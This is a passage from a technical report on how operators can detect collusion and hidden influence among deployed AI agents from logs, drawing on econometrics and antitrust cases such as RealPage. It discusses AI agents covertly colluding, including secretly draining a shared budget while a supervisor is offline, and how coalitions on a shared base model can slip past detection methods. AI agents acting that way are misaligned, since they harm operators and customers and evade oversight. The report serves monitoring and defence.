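If each agent has its own input, the simplest remedy is to use the reduced-form regression to check whether one agent's input affects another's action, instead of relying on correlations between their actions. A common shock adds noise to this regression but does not bias the estimated effects if it is unrelated to the inputs. In the opening example, agent 2's input would have no effect on agent 1's action, however closely the two actions moved together. *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data* already allows for such shocks, because its results do not restrict how the unobserved influences are correlated across agents.

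Inputs and shocks often move together, which can bias the estimated influence. Suppose two sellers' unit costs each have variance one and a correlation of 0.5. The sellers don't interact, but bad news that tends to accompany high costs makes both of them raise their prices. If the effect of the news has a covariance of 0.3 with each cost, a one-unit rise in seller 2's cost will appear in the regression to raise seller 1's price by 0.2. The operator can remove this bias by adding a good measure of the news to the regression, or avoid it by randomising the inputs.

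Even a harmless common shock affects the standard errors. The previous section's test of a five-agent group put the average effect about 4.5 standard errors from zero, but it assumed independent errors. If a common shock gives the agents' unexplained actions a correlation of 0.5, and the inputs are independent, the effect is only about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The operator can allow for this by resampling whole instances, which keeps all the agents' actions in each round together.

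### Subtracting the average

Subtracting the average action in each instance completely removes a shock that raises every agent's incentive to act by the same amount, provided that all agents pass the shock on equally. This holds when every row of W sums to one, because a uniform shock of size α then changes every action by α/(1 − ρ).

Subtracting the average action fails to remove a common shock when some agents have more ties than others. In the three-agent example from the third section, agents 1 and 2 respond to each other with a strength of 0.3, and agent 3 has no ties. A uniform shock of 1 raises the actions of agents 1 and 2 by 1.43 and agent 3's by 1. Subtracting the average of 1.29 leaves +0.14 for agents 1 and 2 and −0.29 for agent 3, so the shock still makes agents 1 and 2 move together.

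De Paula and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the original table of total effects Π can be recovered after the subtraction if the network has no negative weights, each of its rows sums to one, and every agent can reach every other along the ties. Proposition 2 covers the case in which the rows need not sum to one. Each possible network then has its own pattern of responses to a uniform shock, and a transformation that removes the shock for every possible network must turn all of these patterns into zeros. If N of the patterns are linearly independent, the only transformation that does this also turns all the data into zeros.

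The proposition shows that no single transformation works without knowledge of the network. One may still be able to estimate the network and the shock together, but this requires further assumptions.

An operator can test the row-sum condition, because it implies that every row of Π has the same total, (β + γ)/(1 − ρ). A uniform shock that is correlated with the inputs adds the same amount to every row's total, so the totals stay equal when the condition holds. But the condition is least plausible in the deployment an operator worries about most, where a few agents collude and the rest work alone, because the colluders' rows in the network matrix have positive sums while the other rows sum to zero.

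If no agent has any ties, all the rows sum to zero and the subtraction removes a uniform shock completely. An operator can therefore use it to test whether all the agents are working alone. But the subtraction also creates a correlation of −1/(n − 1) between any two of n otherwise independent and equally variable agents. This is negligible for 50 agents, but with only two it is −1, and the subtraction removes any sign of whether they influenced each other.

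If the network is known, the analyst could instead subtract the average action of each agent's neighbours from the agent's own action. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) use this transformation in *Peer Effect Estimation in the Presence of Simultaneous Feedback and Unobserved Confounders*. It removes a shock that hits all connected agents equally. They present it as a way to eliminate feedback between agents, but their transformed equation still contains the inverse matrix that represents the feedback. An operator looking for hidden ties can't use this transformation because it requires knowing each agent's neighbours.

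### Estimating the shocks from the actions

Shocks rarely affect every agent equally. In a factor model, each agent has its own sensitivity to the shock, called a loading. The part of agent i's action that its inputs don't explain is λ_i f_t + e_it, where f_t is the shock in instance t, λ_i is the loading and e_it is everything else. The analyst estimates the shock as the pattern that accounts for the most joint movement, removes it, and looks for ties between agents in what remains.

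The average action of many agents can be an excellent measure of a shock they share, even if nobody recorded the shock. If the shock accounts for half the variance in each of 50 agents' actions, it accounts for 98% of the variance in their average action, because the individual components mostly cancel out.

The method relies on shocks being few and widespread, while ties are sparse. A shock that reaches all 50 agents affects 1,225 pairs, whereas a coalition of five contains only ten. Sparse-plus-low-rank methods use this difference directly. They split a table of covariances, or its inverse, into one part with few non-zero entries and another that a few underlying patterns can generate. The analyst attributes the sparse part to ties and the low-rank part to shocks. (If the analyst splits the inverse covariance table, the sparse part still needs translating into a network, for the reasons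 given in the third section.)

A tightly knit coalition can be both sparse and low-rank. If five agents respond equally to one another, their joint movement looks exactly like a shock that reaches only those five. The analyst has to choose how many factors to remove, and removing enough of them will remove the coalition too. One shock that accounts for half the variance in the actions of 50 agents produces a component with 25.5 times the variance of a single agent's action. Five colluders whose actions have correlations of 0.5 produce a component with 3 times that variance. With a few hundred instances, the colluders' component would be clearly distinguishable from noise, so a standard rule for choosing the number of factors could easily remove it as another common shock.

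Inspecting each factor before removing it is safer. A factor that loads on nearly every agent probably reflects a common shock or ordinary competition. If a factor loads on a few agents that share no vendor, prompt or data source, the operator should investigate those agents.

Factor models can also remove legitimate interdependence. When every agent competes equally for one pool of compute, their ties are dense and follow a single pattern, so the model may treat them as a common shock. This may suit an operator who only wants to find unusual pairs, but the remaining estimates no longer describe the full network.

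### Instruments and negative controls

An instrument is a variable that changes one agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the shock. The agent-specific inputs already serve as instruments. Using an instrument requires an exclusion, the assumption that some effect does not exist, and the data can't fully confirm that assumption.

*Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (Luo, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the requirements for identifying peer effects in pairs of people, with retirement and cognitive performance among couples as the example. Each partner needs an instrument that affects that partner's treatment (here, whether they retire) but not the other's, and that affects the outcome only through that treatment. The instruments must also be unrelated to the unobserved causes. The method also assumes limits on how the unobserved causes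 can change the size of the effects.

With two pricing agents, a change in agent 1's unit cost must be unrelated to the news that moves both prices, and agent 2 must not be able to see the change. Sellers that share a supplier, or colluders that tell each other their costs, violate these conditions. Luo and colleagues also assume that, once the unobserved causes are held fixed, one partner's treatment does not depend on the other's. If the treatment is an agent's price, this assumption rules out the mutual response that the operator is looking for. The estimator therefore does not fit the game, though the two conditions on the cost change are a good guide to choosing an instrument.

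Random assignment can provide an instrument for whole networks. In *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data*, Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) studied Hong Kong students whose teachers assigned their seats and who then chose their own study partners. The seating plan did not depend on the students' abilities, but it made some partnerships more likely. Using it as an instrument, they found that study partners had a substantial positive effect on maths scores. The method requires that seatmates affect a student's scores only by becoming study partners.

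An operator could similarly assign agents at random to shared workspaces at launch. The method also requires a record of the ties the agents formed later. If those ties are hidden, the operator can only measure the effect of the assignment itself. That would still be informative if the agents are not supposed to affect one another at all.

A negative control tests for an effect that should be zero, and finding one warns of a possible shared cause. Suppose agents 7 and 12 both sell in Germany, but only agent 7 sells in Norway. If agent 12's German price is as closely correlated with agent 7's Norwegian price as with agent 7's German price, a shared cause is the likely explanation, because the two agents don't compete in Norway. If the Norwegian correlation is much weaker, the extra correlation must come from something specific to Germany, which could be influence or local news.

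Here too the operator has to defend an exclusion, namely that agent 12's actions in Germany don't affect agent 7's price in Norway. Agent 7 might have one budget for both countries, in which case a price war with agent 12 in Germany could affect its price in Norway. The shared cause must also affect the control about as strongly as it affects the action being studied. Luo and colleagues credit Elwert and Christakis (2008) with using a negative control to detect bias in data on pairs, and describe later methods that use two controls to also correct the bias.

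### Agents that choose similar partners

Testing only the pairs of agents that have exchanged messages narrows the search, but it can introduce a bias called latent homophily, in which agents form ties because they already resemble each other in some unrecorded way.

In a simple example, half the agents have a hidden tendency to take risks, independently of one another. Two agents exchange messages with a probability of 80% if they are alike in this tendency and 20% if they are not. Across all pairs, the tendency has a correlation of zero. Among pairs that exchange messages, 80% are alike, so the correlation is 0.6. If the tendency accounts for half the variance in what the agents do, an operator who selects only these pairs creates a correlation of 0.3 between their actions, even if the messages have no effect.

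Shalizi and Thomas (2011) analysed this problem in social networks. According to Luo and colleagues, they concluded that adjusting for observed characteristics is almost never enough to estimate peer effects reliably from observational data, because unobserved causes remain. The order of events doesn't prove influence either, because if two agents share a lasting tendency, one agent's action yesterday predicts the other's today even if neither influences the other.

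With a long log, the operator can remove an agent's fixed tendency to act more or less than others by subtracting that agent's average over time. This does not remove a tendency to react more strongly to certain events, because that tendency changes how the agent's action moves from one instance to the next. For example, two risk-loving agents would still raise their bids together whenever the market became volatile.

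Starck (2026), in *Improving control over unobservables with network data*, uses homophily to control for traits that researchers can't measure. For example, if friends tend to have similar abilities, a person's friends make a good comparison group. But Starck assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, so the method can't test for influence. It also needs an observed network.

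The operator of AI agents often knows the traits that make them alike, such as their base model, prompt and tools, and can match agents on them, which is harder to do with people. If two pairs of agents have the same configuration but only one pair has exchanged messages, the correlation between the agents' actions should be similar in both pairs unless the messages made a difference. This comparison is less convincing for agents with long histories, because their memories may differ in ways that the configuration doesn't show.

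### Colluders that share a base model

Influence and common shocks are hardest to separate when all members of a coalition, and no outsiders, run on the same base model. In one version of the five-agent example, the agents never interact, and their shared model accounts for half of each action's variance. In another, there is no common shock, but each agent responds to each of the other four with a strength of about 0.13. With suitable benefit variances, both versions produce the same action variances and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of agents.

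Subtracting the group's average from each action removes both the false coalition in the first version and the real one in the second. In both cases, the subtraction itself creates a correlation of −0.25 between every pair. Adding a separate factor for each base model has the same effect. An operator who always removes the common movement of agents on the same model will have few false alarms, but will also miss any coalition that acts as a uniform block.

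Collusion is easier to detect if innocent agents use the same model as the colluders. Suppose 20 agents share a base model and five of them collude. The model contributes a shared component with a variance of 0.5 to each agent's action, and each agent's own component contributes another 0.5. Collusion adds a third component, common to the five colluders, with a variance of 0.25. If the operator subtracts the average action of ten innocent agents from the action of each of the other ten agents, the model's contribution disappears. The colluders' remaining actions then have a correlation of 0.375, compared with about 0.09 for the other five innocent agents. Those five are slightly correlated because the average subtracted from each of them still contains some of the ten agents' own variation.

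This only works if the ten agents are innocent and react to events as the suspects do. The operator could choose them from parts of the deployment that have no contact with the suspects. If the suspects all set prices and the ten agents all manage stock, the ten agents' average will be a poor measure of how the model reacts to price news.

### Placebo agents

If there are no suitable outsiders, the operator can create a placebo agent, a copy of a real agent with the same model, prompt, tools and data but no way to interact with the group. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5. If agent 1 has the same correlation with an isolated copy of agent 2, the configuration and data that agents 1 and 2 share are enough to explain it. If the correlation with the copy is only 0.1, contact probably accounts for most of the difference. Smaller differences take more data to detect. Telling 0.5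 from 0.4 takes about 500 independent instances if the two estimates have independent errors and the operator requires a gap of two standard errors.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in an experiment. Groups of 25 agents, all running on one of three small open models, discussed topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds. The researchers also ran each group's agents alone, so each saw only its own earlier replies. Both versions started from the same first-round texts but used separate streams of random numbers afterwards. The researchers used another model to infer each agent's stance from its text.

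The agents became more alike even without contact. The variance of their stances fell from 0.573 to 0.324 when they worked alone, and to about 0.11 when they talked. Someone who only compared the groups before and after the discussion would have attributed the entire fall to contact, but slightly more than half of it also happened among the isolated agents. Contact still mattered, since groups ended with less variance than their isolated copies in 98 of 108 runs.

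The isolated agents also saw no text from anyone else, so some of the group's additional convergence might come from reading arguments at all, rather than from responding to these particular agents. A stricter placebo would give isolated agents messages of similar length and subject recorded in a different group.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a related design in which large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs. Only some populations could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts made the results extreme and unpredictable. This suggests running the same deployment several times as another check. A shared model should favour roughly the same options in every run, whereas a cascade can end differently depending on which agents act first.

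Pricing agents are harder to isolate because they need a market to respond to. The operator could show a copy of an agent the real market's prices but keep the copy's own price out of that market. The copy could then follow the other agents, but they couldn't respond to it. Comparing the copy with the real agent would reveal influence that depends on two-way exchange, but not simple following. Showing the copy prices from another market would stop it from following these agents, but would also expose it to different news.

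Placebo agents also can't rule out coordination without contact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour. Two separate runs of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for pairs of people. When the prompt offered a reward for matching another language model, the figure rose to 72%, even though the runs had no contact. The models had reasoned about which answer another model would probably choose. Isolated copies with the same incentive would match just as often, so an operator comparing them with the real agents would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the real agents were not trying to coordinate.

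## Separating collusion from ordinary interdependence

Even after ruling out common shocks and establishing that agent 1 responds to agent 2, the operator usually can't tell from the actions alone whether the agents are colluding. Honest agents that compete for the same customers also respond to each other, and valuing another agent's payoff can change an agent's behaviour in the same way as a stronger payoff tie.

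### Adding a weight on the other agent's payoff

In the basic game, agent i maximises only its own payoff u_i. To allow for collusion, let it maximise

u_i + Σ_j κ_ij u_j

The payoff weight κ_ij measures how much agent i values agent j's payoff relative to its own. It is zero when the agents play independently. If it is one for every pair of agents in a group, they maximise their joint payoff.

Agent i's action appears in agent j's payoff in only one place, the term βa_jG_ji a_i. Differentiating with respect to a_i adds κ_ij βG_ji a_j to the earlier first-order condition for each agent j:

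b_i − a_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j + β Σ_j κ_ij G_ji a_j = 0

The best response is therefore

a_i = b_i + Σ_j H_ij a_j, where H_ij = β(G_ij + κ_ij G_ji)

Each entry of the effective matrix H describes a pair of agents, i and j, and has two parts. The first is the effect of j's action on i's own incentives. The second is the effect of i's action on j's incentives, multiplied by the weight i puts on j's payoff. The estimators described earlier recover H, which equals βG only if the second part of every entry is zero.

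If ties are symmetric, H_ij = β(1 + κ_ij)G_ij, so full collusion (κ_ij = 1) doubles the apparent tie. The earlier pair of agents, with b = 1 and a substitute tie of −0.3, each chose 0.769 when they played independently. If each values the other's payoff as much as its own, their actions satisfy a = 1 − 0.6a, so both choose 0.625 and each earns 0.3125 instead of 0.2959. One agent could earn 0.3301 by switching to 0.8125 while the other stayed at 0.625, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff in the current round would switch.

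Two independent agents with a payoff tie of −0.6 would also choose 0.625, as would two agents with a tie of −0.4 that each value the other's payoff half as much as their own. The three pairs' choices match in every instance, so a longer log wouldn't let us tell them apart. For example, if agent 1's marginal benefit rises to 1.1, agent 1 moves to 0.781 and agent 2 to 0.531 in all three pairs.

Any H can be explained without collusion by setting every payoff weight to zero and letting βG equal H. With ten agents, H has 90 entries, but there are 180 unknowns (90 possible payoff ties and 90 possible weights).

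The data can sometimes rule out full collusion. If the agents face the same penalty on larger actions, ½a², joint maximisation makes H_ij and H_ji equal, since both become β(G_ij + G_ji). So if agent 1 responds to agent 2 with a strength of −0.6 and agent 2 responds to agent 1 with a strength of −0.1, they are not maximising the sum of their payoffs. A symmetric H is not evidence of collusion, because honest competition is often symmetric too.

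### Using knowledge of the payoff ties

An operator who knows the payoff ties can solve for the weight:

κ_ij = (H_ij − βG_ij)/(βG_ji)

Operators sometimes have this knowledge because they designed the deployment. The clearest case is a one-way tie. Suppose agent 1 has priority on a computing cluster, so its jobs delay agent 2's but not the reverse. Agent 1 then has no reason of its own to respond to agent 2. If the tie from agent 1's action to agent 2's incentives is −0.3 and agent 1 responds to agent 2 with strength −0.15, then κ_12 = 0.5.

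With two-way ties, the operator also needs to know their size accurately. If the operator believes the tie is −0.3 when it is −0.4, two independent agents will appear to put a weight of κ = 0.33 on each other's payoffs. Weaker ties also make κ less precise, because its standard error is the standard error of H divided by the size of the payoff tie. If the standard error of H is 0.05, the standard error of κ is 0.17 for a tie of 0.3 and 2.5 for a tie of 0.02.

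An operator who doesn't know the ties but is confident that they haven't changed can compare H before and after a suspicious date. If the ties are symmetric, a doubling of H would be consistent with a switch from independent play to full collusion. The operator can't detect collusion this way if it was already under way when the log began.

Comparing the weights across pairs also helps. As the second section described, some language models tend to cooperate when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. Such a model would probably give weight to every agent it meets, whereas a coalition would favour its own members.

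### Coalitions that leave no link

If neither agent's action affects the other's incentives, then G_ij and G_ji are both zero, and H_ij is zero whatever the payoff weights. For example, two agents that sell in separate cities could each give full weight to the other's payoff without producing a link.

The agents could still harm someone else, for example by secretly trying to use up a shared budget whenever their supervisor is offline. This goal raises all their marginal benefits at the same times and leaves H unchanged, so it looks like a common shock. Subtracting the shared movement, as in the previous section, will remove the evidence, so it helps to check first whether the movement has a pattern that no legitimate goal would explain, such as coinciding with the supervisor's absence.

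Some shared goals produce links. Suppose two agents whose payoffs don't depend on each other's actions secretly try to keep their total activity at a target T, and each adds the penalty −½λ(a_1 + a_2 − T)² to its payoff. Each then responds to the other with a strength of −λ/(1 + λ), which is −1/3 when λ = 0.5. The link appears because the amount one agent needs to do depends on what the other has done. The budget-draining goal creates no such link because each agent benefits from spending more whatever the others do.

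### The conduct problem

Economists face the same difficulty with firms and call it the conduct problem. A high price may come from competing firms with high marginal costs (the cost of producing one more unit) or from colluding firms with low ones, and outsiders rarely see these costs.

Suppose an industry sells 4 units at a price of 6, and demand is P = 10 − Q. It could be perfectly competitive with a marginal cost of 6, or a cartel with a marginal cost of 2. If demand rises to P = 12 − Q, the cartel will sell 5 units at 7. But a competitive industry whose marginal cost is 2 + Q would also sell 4 units at 6 before the change and 5 at 7 after it.

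Timothy Bresnahan showed in 1982 that a rotation of the demand curve can distinguish a cartel from a competitive industry. Suppose customers become less sensitive to price, so that demand becomes P = 14 − 2Q, which passes through the original point. The competitive industry stays at 4 units and a price of 6, while the cartel cuts output to 3 units and raises the price to 8.

*Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) confirms the more general condition that a demand change is enough if it leaves the quantity sold the same. The price can be written as P = MC + θ × slope × Q, where MC is marginal cost and θ is zero for perfect competition and one for a cartel. If demand becomes P = 18 − 2Q, the cartel still sells 4 units, but at a price of 10. The two observations give 6 = MC + 4θ and 10 = MC + 8θ, so θ = 1 and MC = 2.

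In a network game, the counterpart is a change of known size in the payoff ties. If a new rule moves a symmetric tie from −0.3 to −0.4, H changes by −0.1 for independent agents and by −0.2 for full colluders. The operator needs to know the size of the change but not the original tie. Knowing only that every tie has grown by 10% doesn't help, because H grows by 10% whether or not the agents collude.

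Kenneth Corts objected in 1999 that such methods measure how prices respond to changes in demand, which may not reflect the size of the markup. For example, a cartel with a marginal cost of 2 might agree to charge 6 regardless of demand. When demand rotates, its price stays at 6, so the test would classify the industry as competitive with a marginal cost of 6. The objection matters for AI agents because, in the pricing experiments described earlier, patient agents often settled at steady prices above the competitive level. A cartel sustained by fear of retaliation may not behave like agents that maximize their combined payoff each round.

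### Conduct tests with instruments

Costs can provide the missing information in some markets. In the linear pricing market from the second section, a seller that puts weight κ on its rival's profit charges

p_i = (D + s·c_i)/(2s) + (1 + κ)(r/2s)·p_j − κ(r/2s)·c_j

The coefficients on the rival's price and the rival's cost sum to r/(2s), the payoff tie. If they are 0.6 and −0.2, the tie is 0.4, and κ is the size of the cost coefficient divided by the tie, 0.2/0.4, or one half. An analyst can recover both coefficients from the total effects of costs on prices, because linear demand fixes the coefficient on a seller's own cost at one half. At full collusion, one seller's cost has no total effect on the other's price, as the third section showed. The same is true when products don't compete, so the analyst must also know that they do.

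The calculation is sensitive to the shape of demand. Suppose the sellers are independent with a tie of 0.4, but curved demand makes the true coefficient on a seller's own cost 0.55. An analyst who assumes this coefficient is 0.5 will estimate κ at about 0.27.

Modern conduct tests therefore estimate demand from data and then compare explanations:

1. Estimate how many customers each product gains or loses when any price changes.
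2. Calculate the markup that each hypothesis, such as competition or collusion, implies for each product.
3. Subtract that markup from the price to get the implied marginal cost.
4. Check whether the unexplained part of the implied cost is related to an instrument that changes markups but should not affect costs, such as the number of similar products nearby.

Under the correct hypothesis, the instrument should be unrelated to the unexplained cost. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) sets out this requirement and allows for the researcher having misspecified demand, costs or both hypotheses. A common version of the test, the Rivers–Vuong test, compares how well two hypotheses fit, so the better-fitting one may still be wrong.

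Hong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct*, test for collusion without estimating demand. Their test relies on colluding firms pricing their products as a single firm would. In logit, a standard demand model, the markup on each product is 1/(α(1 − S)), where α is customers' sensitivity to price and S is the combined market share of all the products priced together. A better rival product lowers S and therefore the markup, while a better product from a colluding partner raises both.

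The test compares two regressions of prices on product characteristics. The first assumes competition and uses the total characteristics of the firm's other products. The second also includes suspected partners' products in those totals, and a significantly better fit for it is evidence of collusion. The test can miss weak coordination because, with equal numbers of own and partner products, the first regression fits better as long as partner products affect the price less than about 41% as strongly as the firm's own.

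Hong and colleagues applied the test to two Korean markets. For new cars, the test favoured joint profit maximisation within each parent company over both independent brands and wider collusion. This result is a useful check, because brands with the same parent have an obvious reason to price jointly. For instant noodles, they found no price collusion in the 2010s, although the competition authority remained suspicious.

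An operator could run this test on pricing agents that each manage several products, using only prices and product characteristics. The test can't be run if each agent has only one product, and it can mislead if agents share suppliers, because a rival's product choices may then change an agent's costs.

### Rental software in the United States

The most detailed conduct test of deployed pricing software is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), which studies American apartments. RealPage and other companies sell software that recommends rents to landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim collected records of which management companies had adopted such software and matched those records with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019.

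They first looked for a benign effect, in which the software helps landlords react faster to the market. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used the software charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than comparable buildings that didn't. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had lower occupancy.

Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software only made landlords react faster, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction. Costs could still explain the pattern, so they estimated demand in ten cities and ran a pairwise conduct test. Their parameter τ is the payoff weight κ between landlords that use the same software.

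| Users tested | Period | Joint profit against own profit |
|---|---|---|
| LRO, a rival product until RealPage bought it | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| RealPage's own software | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| All users after the purchase | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

Positive values favour joint profit maximisation, and values above 1.96 are statistically significant. Before the purchase, the joint-profit model fitted significantly better for each product's users, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After the purchase, the result for full coordination was not significant, though some lower weights fitted significantly better than a weight of zero. Calder-Wang and Kim think the two systems had not yet merged in practice.

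They estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The Calder-Wang and Kim conference slides give $53 per apartment, but this assumes that all users of the merged software coordinate, which the test did not establish.

The result also depends on the demand estimates. In the 2026 version, a 1% rise in one building's rent reduces its demand by about 3.3%, and a 1% rise across all the buildings in the data reduces their total demand by 1.3%. In the 2024 version, the figures were 4.8% and 1.9%, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which used them in *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024). Less sensitive demand generally implies higher markups under both hypotheses, so a change this large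 matters for the dollar estimate.

In the 2026 column *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that landlords have little to gain from coordination. Average occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. They add that better forecasts make landlords less inclined to hold apartments empty in the hope of higher rents. Two of the column's authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

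Their argument is about the size of the effect and doesn't show that the payoff weight is zero. An increase of $25 is about 1.7% of the average rent in the ten-city sample, so both sides describe a modest effect per apartment. But the argument does raise a problem for the test, because if full buildings compete only weakly, the payoff ties are small and the weight is hard to estimate.

The joint-profit model could also fit better because landlords share information. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to distinguish this from collusion. They calculate the range of marginal costs that could explain the observed rents under any pattern of information in a one-shot game. If no plausible costs could explain the rents, some other factor would be needed, such as the threat of future punishment.

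### Petrol stations in Germany

The German evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison instead of a conduct test. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of stations that used it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how they did this in an article with the same main title.

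The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand as an instrument. They reasoned that headquarters may subsidise the software. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, and the effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for local monopolies. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

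Better demand predictions would also benefit a monopolist, so the contrast with monopolies suggests that the software weakened competition. The researchers also found that in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Faster monitoring alone should speed up both reactions, so this asymmetry suggests punishment more strongly than the speed does.

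The evidence still doesn't show an agreement. The instrument fails if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time. The researchers also didn't know whether competing stations used the same software. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, rated an early version of the study, Assad's 2020 working paper, as weak positive evidence. That version reported increases of 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. Bichler and colleagues and Doane and colleagues still quote the 28% figure.

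### Many payoffs fit the same behaviour

These studies test whether firms act as if they were maximising joint profit. An operator may also want to know what the agents are trying to achieve. Inverse game theory and multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning aim to infer players' payoffs from their behaviour, and face the same obstacle.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two hunters who each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. An observer sees both hunt the stag every time. If this is an equilibrium, neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. That restricts how four of the game's eight payoffs compare and leaves the other four completely free. These two symmetric games both fit:

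| One hunter's payoff | Both hunt stag | It alone hunts stag | It alone hunts hare | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second game | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

In the first game, a hunter does better with the stag whatever the other does. The second game has two more equilibria, in which one hunts the stag and the other the hare. An observer who has only seen both hunters choose the stag can't tell which game they are playing, so can't predict what one will do if the other switches to the hare.

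The ambiguity remains in linear-quadratic games even if the observer recovers each player's strategy exactly. In *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) study players who continuously steer a shared system. They estimate how each player responds to the system's state, then calculate every combination of payoffs that would make those responses an equilibrium. Each player has its own set of possible payoffs, and any payoff from one set can be combined with any from the others, so once the strategies are known, learning one player's payoff does not narrow down another's. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) finds the same structure in a related class of games.

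When different payoffs explain the behaviour equally well, software that returns a single answer has to choose among them. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), for example, adds an optimisation step to make this choice. Another rule could select different payoffs, so an operator shouldn't assume the result is the agent's actual goal.

Observing agents' mistakes can help reveal their payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi propose a version of the problem in which players choose somewhat randomly and pick worse actions less often, so the frequencies of their actions provide information about payoffs that a single fixed choice would not. Language models do vary their answers, but this helps only if they make worse mistakes less often. Even a perfect method would recover only the objective the agent acts on. For a colluder, that objective is u_i + Σ_j κ_ij u_j, and the operator would still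 need to know u_i to find the weights κ_ij.

Prices may be high even when no seller puts any weight on a rival's payoff. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers that care only about immediate profit and estimate demand from past data with standard statistical methods. The model excludes communication, tacit collusion and punishment. Prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but both sellers repeatedly drift up to collusive prices before cutting them. Calder-Wang and Kim similarly suggest that rental software could set high rents because it underestimates how sensitive tenants are to price. An operator who fitted the static game to such episodes might estimate a positive κ even though neither seller valued the other's profit.

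### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law deals with this uncertainty by looking for an agreement. Without one, matching high prices count only as parallel conduct, which is usually legal. A ban on parallel conduct would be hard to obey, because a firm can't compete sensibly while ignoring its rivals. Clark and Ershov say authorities have also focused on communication because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and because people's pricing rules are hidden in their heads.

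They point out that the second reason is weaker for algorithms, whose rules are in the code. Some economists therefore want authorities to prohibit particular pricing rules instead of looking for communication. Prohibiting a rule is harder with a language model, since nobody can read its pricing rule directly from its weights.

ICLE, a law and economics research centre that has filed court briefs against broad theories of algorithmic collusion, defends the existing approach. It argues that automating a lawful activity, such as checking competitors' public prices, doesn't make it unlawful. It says enforcers should have to prove that competitors agreed to act together, not just that they used the same analytical tool.

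Shared pricing software does not fit neatly into these categories, as the renters' lawsuit against RealPage shows. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court acknowledged coordination on pricing between competing landlords but declined to treat it as straightforward price-fixing, which is illegal even without proof of its effects. It chose a standard that weighs the effects on competition because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, did not always follow the software's recommendations and had no way of punishing one another.

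The federal government settled its separate case against RealPage in November 2025. According to slides by Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public information when its software runs and to remove features that limit price cuts. It did not admit wrongdoing. Calder-Wang and Kim also warn in the slides that the conduct test is not forensic evidence of collusion or price-fixing. In their paper, they suggest that a positive result could help justify an investigation with access to the software.

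### Acting without proof of intent

An operator doesn't need to meet a court's standard of proof before changing a deployment. If the two agents in the example are producing goods, customers receive 1.25 units in total whether the agents are colluding with a tie of −0.3 or competing with a tie of −0.6. An operator who has promised customers 1.5 units has a reason to change the deployment in either case.

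The remedy still depends on the cause. If colluders rely on a private channel, closing it could return output to about 1.54 units. Closing it would not change the independent agents' output, so the operator would have to change their incentives or add more agents. If the operator can't tell which case applies, the easiest reversible measure is a sensible first step.

Acting on effects also requires a benchmark for what the agents would do without collusion, which again requires knowing their payoffs. A strict limit on responses could also remove useful behaviour, such as the rent cuts that software users made during the recession. And an operator who waits for visible harm could miss a dormant arrangement. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) found that, in a small pricing game, 27 of 28 equilibria with competitive prices also contained strategies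 that could sustain a higher price.

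## Changing one agent's incentives to see who responds

A long log may contain too little variation to reveal a network. The earlier pair of agents, with a substitute tie of −0.3, started at 1 and adjusted to each other, with each change 30% as large as the one before. In a log rounded to two decimals, every entry from the fifth on is 0.77. Ten thousand such entries are no more useful than one, and they fit two agents with b = 0.77 that ignore each other equally well.

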